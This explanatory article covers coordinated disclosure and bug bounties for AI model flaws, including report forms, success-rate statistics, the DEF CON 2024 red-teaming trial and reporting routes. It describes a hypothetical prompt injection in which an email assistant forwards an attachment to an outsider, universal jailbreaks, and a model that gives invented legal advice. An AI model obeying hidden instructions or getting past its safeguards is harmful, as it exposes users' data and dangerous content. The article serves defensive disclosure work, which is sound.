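# Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties for flaws in AI models

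## What coordinated disclosure is, and how a flaw in an AI model differs from a software bug

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling security faults in computer products. Someone outside a company finds a fault and reports it privately, the company gets time to repair it, and then one or both publish the details. Software makers and security researchers worked out the practice over about four decades, with much argument. It now has coordinating bodies, a system for numbering faults and a scale for rating their severity, and many companies pay for good reports.

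Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to extend coordinated disclosure to artificial intelligence. Part of any AI product is ordinary software, and the existing disclosure process works well enough for that part. But the answers come from a trained model, a very large set of numbers that a computer has fitted to example data, and no programmer wrote its behaviour line by line. When a model gives instructions for making a weapon, or forwards private email because a stranger hid a command in a message, most steps of the software disclosure process need rethinking.

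### The practice in software

*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a process of gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it among everyone with a stake, and telling the public what is wrong and what to do about it. CERT/CC has brokered vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *Why We Wrote This Guide* says that whoever finds a vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

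Suppose a researcher discovers that opening a certain image in a photo program lets an attacker take over the computer. She reports it privately to the program's maker, perhaps with a working demonstration, called a proof of concept. The maker reproduces the fault, finds the mistake in the code, fixes it and sends users a new version, called a patch. The researcher waits to publish until the end of a disclosure window, which often lasts 90 days. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the fault while users are unprotected, and the deadline discourages the maker from neglecting the report.

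People in the field used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC and many other organisations dropped the phrase because vendors (the companies that make the products) and finders used it to accuse each other of being irresponsible. Vendors objected to finders publishing before a patch existed, while finders objected to how long vendors took to patch. People still disagree about timing and how much detail to publish.

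A disclosure programme is a company's official, unpaid channel for outsiders to report faults. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, usually under a "scope" document that lists which faults qualify. Some companies run both. Under its policy on numbering vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge any report within three business days and offers the finder public credit, but only reports made through its bounty programme may earn money.

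Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has given publicly disclosed vulnerabilities an identifier, such as CVE-2019-20634, and a short public record, so that people know they are discussing the same fault. MITRE, an American non-profit, leads the programme and lets other bodies, including many software makers, assign numbers. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that when US federal rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only faults with a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools also depend on these numbers, so organisations tend to overlook faults without one when they routinely decide what to repair.

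The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Some concern how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. Others concern the damage to confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the system or its data without permission) and availability (the system keeps running). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels a score of 9.0 or more "critical".

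### Flaws, incidents and jailbreaks

"Vulnerability" is too narrow a word for everything that can go wrong with an AI model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, therefore uses "flaw" as its basic term. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It defines an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Its definition of a vulnerability is the same as that of a hazard, but security specialists use the first term and safety engineers the second. In practice, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit deliberately.

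A medical chatbot that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose has a flaw. A safety engineer would call that flaw a hazard, even though no attacker is involved. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If an outsider can make the chatbot reveal other patients' records, that flaw is also a vulnerability.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets past the safeguards consistently and across a wide range of topics. This makes it far more useful to someone with bad intentions than a jailbreak that works for only one question.

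In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim of someone else, who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads and follows. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field of a web form, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model takes in its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such models as "inherently confusable". It advises managing the risk, chiefly by using non-AI controls to limit what the system can do once someone has fooled it.

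### What changes when the faulty thing is a model

People still disagree about whether AI flaws call for new rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, treats the question of whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional ones as open. It found that only 18% of the vendors explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. The argument for new rules rests on six differences between AI flaws and software bugs, some much stronger than others.

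Most software bugs recur whenever someone repeats the conditions that caused them, whereas a language model usually chooses its words partly by chance and may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth. People also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. One junk message that slips through is hardly worth reporting, and even thousands may only require fresh training data, but an easy method for getting mail past the filter deserves a report. Other outputs are at the opposite extreme, where a developer cannot accept them even once. Between these extremes, a report is a statistical claim, and a finder who picks unrepresentative examples can get it wrong in good faith. The claim may also be impossible to check later, because developers update hosted models without showing users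 which version they have.

AI models often have no written specification to violate. A buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, is a mistake in any program, but whether a model's answer is a mistake depends on what the developer meant the model to do. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta, which published an extensive model card (a document setting out a model's purpose and limits) for Llama 2, with Mistral, which offered its model as a base for other people's systems and published a sparse card. The same objectionable output might contradict Meta's documentation but not Mistral's. The FLARE-AI definition addresses this by also counting implicit policies, but that leads to arguments over what a developer implied.

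Nobody can fix a model by correcting a faulty line, and this difference disrupts the software disclosure routine more than any other. As Spring and colleagues wrote of attacks on machine learning, "we do not know what lines of code to change". A developer can retrain the model, change its architecture, narrow its stated purpose or add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. These measures usually make the bad behaviour rarer without removing its cause. Participants at the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) recognised that this "unpatchability" is a problem for disclosure. The routine exists to keep a vulnerability secret until a patch is ready, so if no patch is coming, there is no set point at which secrecy should end.

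A repair can also get in the way of legitimate use. Fixing the photo program barely affects its honest users, but a model that refuses more of the dangerous questions will probably also refuse some innocent ones from chemists and nurses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports on a prototype safeguard for which no tester found a universal jailbreak, but which refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of computing power. A later version greatly reduced both problems and was about as robust.

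Rival AI models often share a flaw. Software products do too, but usually because they share code, so the finder can start with a list of the products containing that code. The same jailbreak can work on competing language models that have no known component in common. Longpre and colleagues add that companies receiving such reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to write to every affected developer separately. The difference from software is one of degree, and software's remedy, a coordinating body that forwards reports, looks like the right starting point.

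Finally, many of the harms are not security breaches. A model that explains how to culture a pathogen, or favours one ethnic group in hiring, has not revealed its owner's secrets, altered any data or stopped running normally. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules also generally exclude the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection techniques, a description that fits most safety classifiers.

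### How researchers adapted the idea

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of threats, already raised the main questions: whether the norm of private disclosure should extend to AI, what "patching" an AI system would mean, and whether it might be better to presume every AI system vulnerable, which would make private warnings unnecessary.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. They had a real case in VU#425163, a note in which CERT/CC warned that an attacker can craft inputs to make a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) give wrong answers if it was trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method for fitting neural networks, so the warning applied to an algorithm in use almost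 everywhere.

It is hard to find a vendor to fix a flaw in gradient descent. Nobody owns the algorithm, the researchers who first described it cannot repair other people's products, and no list shows which products use it. The flaw is also hard to score. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which for a general algorithm could be a car crash. An attacker might strike over a network, with little difficulty, no login and no action by the victim, and the effects could spread from the model to the whole vehicle. The resulting score was 10.0, the maximum, even with the damage to confidentiality set at none. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scale was at fault.

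They then read the CVE rules of the time closely and found that VU#425163 seemed to qualify for a CVE number. Several of the authors and CERT/CC analysts disagreed. They considered it a category of weakness that belonged in the companion list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where "buffer overflow" is an entry and each overflow in a particular product is an example. Many organisations have to fix any numbered vulnerability promptly, but this one had no patch to install.

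Numbering individual trained models looked more workable. Their example was a printed T-shirt whose pattern hid the wearer from two popular person-detecting models. An advisory could usefully recommend requiring uniforms or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with ink. But by their account, every trained model of the day was open to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would carry an unresolved number from release. They also predicted a clash of customs, since researchers who attacked machine learning normally published without warning anyone. They did not recommend for or against the numbers.

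*Securing AI* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that patches for machine learning often fix only part of a flaw and have serious drawbacks, and that some vendors will be unable or unwilling to supply them. This leaves more of the burden on users, so a disclosure should inform them as well as the vendor and should emphasize ways to limit the damage. The paper also notes that a flaw may affect only one customer's adapted copy of a model. Its claim that attacks on machine learning were brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats has held up poorly, given that companies now pay for jailbreaks precisely because they work consistently.

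In 2024, Cattell and colleagues made the most complete proposal, which they called "coordinated flaw disclosure". It keeps the outline of software disclosure but replaces the general definition of a vulnerability with a document specific to each system. The vendor publishes this document, a card that states the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, which excludes known problems that the vendor will not or cannot resolve within a year. A flaw is unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the card covers the behaviour, and accepts or rejects the report.

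A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel. The CVE Program and the commercial bounty platforms already offer appeals, on which this proposal is modelled, but this panel has a harder job because the dispute may depend on statistics that only the vendor holds. A vendor might say that the finder's samples are biased and that the model meets its target overall. The panel can ask for the vendor's data, examine it in confidence, and either uphold the rejection or recognise the flaw, which obliges the vendor to begin work on it. Cattell and colleagues also expected people to use general-purpose models in ways that no model card mentions. If such a use becomes common, the panel can recommend bringing it into scope, or advise publishing the flaw even though it is out of scope.

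The proposal's weak point is that the vendor writes the standard the panel uses to judge reports. A short model card contains few claims for a report to contradict, and the one-year exclusion could put prompt injection entirely out of scope, as one of the proposal's sample scope statements does for a model without protections. The provision for common uses partly addresses these problems. Cattell and colleagues acknowledged that no standard for model cards existed, and planned a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention in which vendors would answer reports and a panel would settle disputes.

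The CVE Program takes a narrower approach. Its rules now forbid refusing a flaw a CVE number solely because the technology is AI, but the usual tests of security impact still apply. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the programme's working group on AI held that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that yields to a hostile prompt is working as its training shaped it, and that the failure belongs to the application that let the prompt through. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model in which somebody deliberately planted a backdoor during training. The reasoning is persuasive for an email assistant with too many permissions, because its maker can remove them. It helps less when the harm is the text the model produces, because the only part of the application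 left to repair is an imperfect filter.

Prompt injection now has an entry in the weakness list, roughly where the CERT/CC analysts of 2020 would have put it. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, shows 29 catalogued vulnerabilities that cite the entry. Jailbreaks mostly remain outside this system. Someone who reports a serious security bug in software that OpenAI distributes can generally expect a CVE number, but the company's policy sends jailbreak reports to a separate channel for safety reports.

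## Writing a flaw report that a developer can act on

A developer who receives a flaw report tries to reproduce the behaviour, decides whether it breaks a policy, and passes the report to a team that can make changes. Any of these steps can stall if the finder did not write down a fact they had when they discovered the flaw.

### What the report should contain

Suppose a researcher is testing an assistant that summarizes a user's email. She sends her own test account a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant sometimes follows it and forwards an attachment to an outside address. Her report on this prompt injection might read as follows.

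| Item | Her entry | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X, November release, extended reasoning off | Testing the same model |
| Access route | The webmail product, not the programming interface | Testing with the same filters and standing instructions |
| Time | 12 November, 14:10 to 16:30 UTC, with session identifiers | Finding the original exchanges in the logs |
| Description | The assistant forwarded an attachment that the user had not asked it to send | Understanding the problem in one reading |
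| Steps to reproduce | Full text of the email and the user's request; a new session for each run | Repeating the test |
| Policy violated | The help page's promise that the assistant asks before sending anything | Deciding whether this is a flaw |
| Who could be harmed | Anyone whose assistant reads mail from strangers | Setting priorities |
| Public status | Not public; no other developer told; she plans to publish | Judging how urgent a repair is |
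| Frequency | 6 of 40 runs, with all 40 transcripts | Knowing how many tries a fair check needs |

A model's name rarely identifies what the finder tested. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product. The developers they consulted wanted all of these details. Some also wanted the reporter's country, because laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act impose duties that depend on it. Session identifiers help the developer find the log of the original exchange, which survives later updates to the model. A finder who cannot tell which version answered should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

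The description should state both what the model did and what it should have done, quoting the developer's published promise if there is one. Guesses about the cause are less useful. Academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues pointed out that outsiders often cannot tell whether training data or the developer's standing instructions produced the behaviour, especially in a closed system.

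A report should address a flaw's harm both to individual users and to society, because the two can differ. A model that flatters its users may do little damage to any one of them but a good deal to a society in which millions consult it. Developers and coordinators also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first.

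### The AI Flaw Report and FLARE-AI

In March 2025, 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a standard form for flaw reports, the AI Flaw Report. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The form covers the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Software fills in some fields on submission, and others are optional. The form's elements come from software security and from existing collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm AI has already caused.

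The form also has tags, short labels that help recipients sort and prioritise reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how organisations could subscribe to these tags. For example, Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency every report tagged "Impacts: Cybersecurity". This depends on finders choosing the right tags from a shared vocabulary and on somebody running the subscriptions, a job the 34 authors would give to a new coordination centre.

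For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding "statistical validity metrics", which measure how often the undesirable output appears in response to relevant prompts. Relevance matters because a finder can make almost any rate look high or low by choosing which prompts to count.

FLARE-AI turns the idea into a working web form. It opens with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
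- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions determine the report's type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions follow. Someone reporting a medical chatbot's dosage error, for example, need not answer questions about an attacker's resources. Only 6 fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

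If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing evidence of child sexual abuse material can be a crime. Child-safety organisations had suggested a second track, in which the prompts and images would go to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while FLARE-AI would take a sanitised report that identified the model. The form as built is stricter, so a developer has to learn of the flaw some other way. The finder should stop testing, attach nothing and follow the authorities' instructions, even though the usual advice is to repeat a test and attach the results.

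The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a text format with labelled fields and links that tell other software what each label refers to. An incident database or a developer's tracking system can read it without anyone retyping it, and the reporter can download it without sending it to anyone. A report in this format can still be unclear. A sample report by Longpre and colleagues, about a method for extracting part of a commercial model's internal numbers, names GPT-3.5-Turbo in its title, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Its entry for how common the flaw is contains only the word "uncommon". Software could route this file, but someone would still have to write back to ask which model to test.

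To design the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bug bounty companies, incident databases and universities. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and asked for an "unknown" option and space to explain each uploaded file. The designers also renamed a field called "policy violations", which could read as an admission that the reporter had broken the rules, to "potential policy violations".

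Finders and recipients disagreed mainly about the form's length. Finders wanted few compulsory questions and warned that a long form would put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the reports. Conditional questions only partly resolve this conflict. Steps to reproduce and statistical evidence are optional, so a reporter can complete the form properly and still give the developer little to test.

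Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps developers handle them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work. Their consultation could show only that experts found particular faults in the prototypes and that the designers fixed them. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the system on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration version, which delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcomed it as a first step but noted that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

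### Stating how often the behaviour occurs

The researcher with the email assistant saw the attachment leave in 6 of 40 runs, a rate of 15%. Another 40 runs would probably give a somewhat different number, so she should report a range as well. Wilson's method, which dates from 1927, suits small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

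(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.15 and n = 40, this gives 0.18 ± 0.11, or about 7% to 29%. If many researchers repeated the exercise and each calculated a range this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

The formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 4% to 26% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 runs with known true rates. Even with 100 runs, its "95%" ranges contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a tester sees no bad outputs, the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the flaw absent. Wilson's method gives an upper limit of about 9% after 40 clean runs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's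 method or a simple Bayesian one, which gives almost the same range for 6 in 40. Free software calculates both.

A 15% success rate is more serious than it may sound because an attacker can try more than once. Someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85^20). If the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the range, the chance is still about 77%. An attacker can also spread the attempts across different people, and one who sends the message to a thousand users of the email assistant should expect it to work on about 150 of them. These figures assume that one attempt does not affect the next, and they would be lower if the developer noticed the pattern and blocked the sender.

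The same arithmetic applies when a developer checks a report too quickly. If the flaw appears in 15% of attempts, five attempts will miss it 44% of the time. "We could not reproduce this" therefore means little without the number of attempts. If the report includes the number of attempts the reporter made, the developer knows how many to make.

Bounty rules often require a flaw to be reproducible. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists "consistently reproducible" as a condition of one OpenAI programme, and OpenAI (2026) sets that programme's bar for prompt injection at 50% of attempts. Requiring a flaw to appear every time would exclude much of what goes wrong with language models. A threshold of half is clearer than "consistently" and saves the developer from investigating flukes, but it excludes the email flaw, whose whole range from 7% to 29% lies below it. Proving that a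 flaw meets the threshold also takes more than 20 successes in 40 runs, since that result is compatible with any true rate from 35% to 65%. A finder needs at least 27 successes before the Wilson range lies entirely above half.

A better test for a model is whether the success rate is reproducible. If the email flaw's true rate is 15%, a second batch of 40 runs will contain between 2 and 10 successes about 19 times out of 20. A developer who follows the steps and gets 4 successes has confirmed the report. Whether a flaw with that rate deserves a bounty or urgent repair depends on how much harm each success does and how easily an attacker can try again.

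Forty runs of one email support a claim about that email only, whichever of these calculations the researcher uses. To claim that the assistant obeys hidden instructions in general, she has to vary the wording, the position of the instruction and the task. Results from variations on one message tend to resemble each other, so she must then be careful how she counts them. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples of such clustered data, even the usual correction to the textbook formula gave unreliable ranges. If she ran eight different emails five times each and all six successes came from two of them, she should include that in the report.

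A finder who tries 50 wordings and reports the most successful one will usually overstate its success rate, because part of its success was luck. To correct for this, she can choose the wording first, run it again from the start and count only the new runs. Attaching every transcript, including the failures, lets the developer check the result.

### The trial at DEF CON in 2024

In August 2024, the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, asked several hundred people to write reports of this kind. This was the trial that Cattell and colleagues had planned for their coordinated flaw disclosure scheme. According to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, participants the year before had looked for single examples of models behaving badly, but this time the organisers wanted proper evaluations. The target was OLMo, an open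 language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event in *To Err is AI*. Many of them helped run it or judge the reports, but their account is frank.

The organisers wrote a model card that made deliberately unachievable claims for OLMo, and they defined a flaw as behaviour that violated the card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Judges graded each report on significance (is it important?), evidence (does the data support it?) and consistency (does it contradict the documentation?). The AI Village rubric allowed judges to answer with a code such as C:U/S:V/E:A when they were too busy to write more. The code was modelled on the strings that accompany CVSS scores.

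Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Most reports failed the first stage of review, usually because they showed only one instance of a known weakness. Participants accustomed to software security had treated one working example as proof.

Half a day into the event, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 for anyone who showed that the model card needed changing, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They also added a $50 payment for a single prompt that violated the card. The small payment kept people interested, but it also let a participant with one jailbreak produce many examples and claim $50 for each. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks.

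McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He began by submitting single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. He then earned some $50 payments and was annoyed again when those stopped. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations and finished with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. One case is weak evidence for a payment scheme, but it suggests that finders can quickly learn to write statistical reports if someone teaches them.

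Another participant, with a background in policy research, tested the uses that the model card implied. The card could be read as supporting legal advice, and the participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. Other documentation from the Allen Institute already ruled out this use, but participants had not seen it. The judges accepted the report and amended the card.

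The organisers caused some of the trouble. While reading reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models. Participants could not have known this, just as users of a commercial product seldom know which filters stand between them and the model. Often the most an outsider can do is record precisely how they accessed the model.

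The tools also lacked a way for participants to label each output as harmful or harmless, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable thing to add. Without labels, a claimed rate rests on a free-text description, and judges who spot-checked reports found several whose arguments did not match their own data. They could check because the system had logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the runs that failed. An ordinary emailed report offers no such assurance, which is a good reason to attach complete transcripts and state what counted as a success.

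The exercise showed that, under favorable conditions, outsiders can produce statistical reports and a developer can judge them. Participants had free access to the model, staff to help improve their drafts, and legal and other experts in the room to settle questions such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Most were hackers with similar interests, and the judges thought this made 200 reports manageable. A company with millions of users will receive more varied reports and cannot coach each reporter in person.

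### Dividing the work between finder and developer

Each extra field in a report takes more of the finder's time, and many finders are volunteers, but leaving a field out makes more work for the developer. Since McGregor and colleagues wrote, AI tools have changed this balance by making reports take far less effort to produce, as maintainers of ordinary software have already discovered.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he recalls a flood of polite, confident reports about functions that did not exist, which led the project to end its bug bounty in February 2026. The reports then improved, but the workload remained. He says they are now mostly competent but often describe harmless bugs or repeat one another, and each takes hours or days to assess. Better reports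 take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. He also quotes an estimate by Contrast Security that an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and that half an hour of an engineer's time on each would cost $128,000.

Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, reports similar complaints from Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, who says some maintainers have stopped accepting submissions even though most of the bugs are probably real. He advises people who find flaws to report only high-quality findings, make each report readable by a single person, and use their own resources to coordinate the disclosure. OpenAI's programme had also developed and tested 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

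Outsiders can rarely supply a patch for a closed model. The nearest equivalent is a varied set of labeled examples that the developer can use to test a repair or train a safety classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is another reason for a report to describe the method used to get the offending answer as well as the answer itself. The "thumbs-down" buttons in chat products are weak in this respect because they have no space to describe the method.

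Software can now easily run a test 40 times and label the results, so asking a skilled finder for a rate, a range and the transcripts is no longer much of a burden. But the same software can produce sound statistics for a thousand trivial findings, so requiring statistics will not protect a developer from a flood of reports. A short opening statement of what happened, which promise it broke and who could be hurt helps more, because a reviewer can use it to reject or promote the report before opening the data. The judges at DEF CON worked this way, fully reviewing only the reports that had passed quicker checks.

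Developers can make reporting easier as well. They have the version history, logs and filter settings, so a button that attaches a session identifier to a report would spare finders from reconstructing those details. Some developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted asked for such automatic links. Developers can also publish a sample of an acceptable report, which many DEF CON participants lacked.

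An ordinary user who has seen something alarming once should be able to report it without running an experiment. McGregor and colleagues recommend building the process around systematic failures but leaving a limited way to recognise single examples. The evidence required should also depend on the harm. Forty runs are reasonable for a claim that a model gives biased hiring advice. If one answer contains usable instructions for a chemical weapon, the developer should accept the report on that answer alone and do the repeated testing itself, because every further run by the finder creates another copy of the instructions.

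## Finding a place to send the report, and the legal terms attached

A security flaw in software usually goes to the maker's security team, but a flaw in an AI model may have several obvious destinations or none. Some developers pay for a jailbreak only if the finder agrees to keep it secret indefinitely, and others offer only a general email address. The finder may also have broken the developer's terms of service while testing, so it is worth checking what protection each route offers before sending a report.

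### The available routes

| Route | Example | What it accepts | What the finder can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security programme | Anthropic's public bug bounty | Faults in code and infrastructure, but no jailbreaks | A reply within three business days and possible payment |
| Private bounty | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, from accepted applicants | $50,000 for a success, under a secrecy agreement |
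| In-product button | Google's "thumbs-down" | Complaints about a single answer | No acknowledgement and no way to follow progress |
| General email address | xAI's safety address | Problems with the model's behaviour | An automated reply, in the one case on record here |
| Public coordinator | CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's system | Help in reaching developers, and possibly a public advisory |
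| Incident database | AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities from any system | A public record, but no repair |
| Personal contact | An employee who works on safeguards | Whatever that person agrees to pass on | Attention, with no formal promise |

Most developers design their security programmes for code and exclude much of what a model writes. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (made-up facts) and asks people to email them to a separate address. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its programme and sends the fourth, content violations, elsewhere.

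The researcher with the email assistant has a better chance of finding a place to send her report than someone with a jailbreak. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 that covers hidden text that hijacks a user's assistant, but her attack succeeds too rarely to qualify. OpenAI also considers some flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Its safety and security teams can pass reports between their two programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

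OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme and runs private programmes for particular harms. In July 2026, it made its bounty for biological risks an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and if accepted they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. This process suits people who plan to look for jailbreaks, but it is a poor route for someone who already has one and wants to tell the developer the same day.

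Public coordinators and databases take reports about any company's product. Besides CERT/CC, they include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which collects security incidents, and MITRE's ATLAS project, which documents attacks on AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Databases help researchers and policymakers see patterns, but a finder with a working jailbreak should try the developer or a coordinator first, since a public entry could alert attackers before the developer fixes the flaw.

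### How 12 reporting systems compare

The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared before designing FLARE-AI have little in common. Only three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The shortest form, which OpenAI hosts with the bounty company Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE ATLAS's, has 53. CISA requires the most fields, up to 20, while the Bugcrowd form requires 4.

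One company's forms can differ considerably. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content has 12 to 15 fields, more than its Bugcrowd form, and gives reporters fewer ways to follow up. Longpre and colleagues found no path to public disclosure and no coordination with outsiders for reports made through it.

The comparison records only whether public disclosure is allowed, though the conditions can be strict. In its current bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell third parties that a flaw even exists until they have the company's written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation. They do let researchers report similar flaws in other companies' services, which matters when a jailbreak works on several models.

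Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some details have since changed. For example, Anthropic has closed the unpaid disclosure programme its form belonged to and moved that programme's reports to the bounty. A finder should therefore check the current rules and save a dated copy. Anthropic promises that flaws disclosed before a policy change stay under the old version, and a saved copy makes that promise easier to rely on.

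Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's included guidance on child sexual abuse material, although Google's programme directed researchers to its form for illegal content. The lack of guidance elsewhere could put reporters in legal trouble.

Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that reporting routes existed, especially OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or could not tell which one suited a particular flaw. Longpre and colleagues do not say how many researchers this was. The researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC, which are more familiar to software security specialists. The confusion is understandable, because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Anthropic's bounty rules give one email address for jailbreaks, while its list of voluntary commitments gives another. FLARE-AI has a page that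 describes 15 reporting systems and when to use each, which should help researchers who know about it.

### What happens to reports sent by email or button

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with the model and directs people who find them to that address. He attached screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to the essay that he and Gleave published ten months later. The essay does not include a response from the company, now called SpaceXAI, so it remains unclear whether anybody read the report or acted on it.

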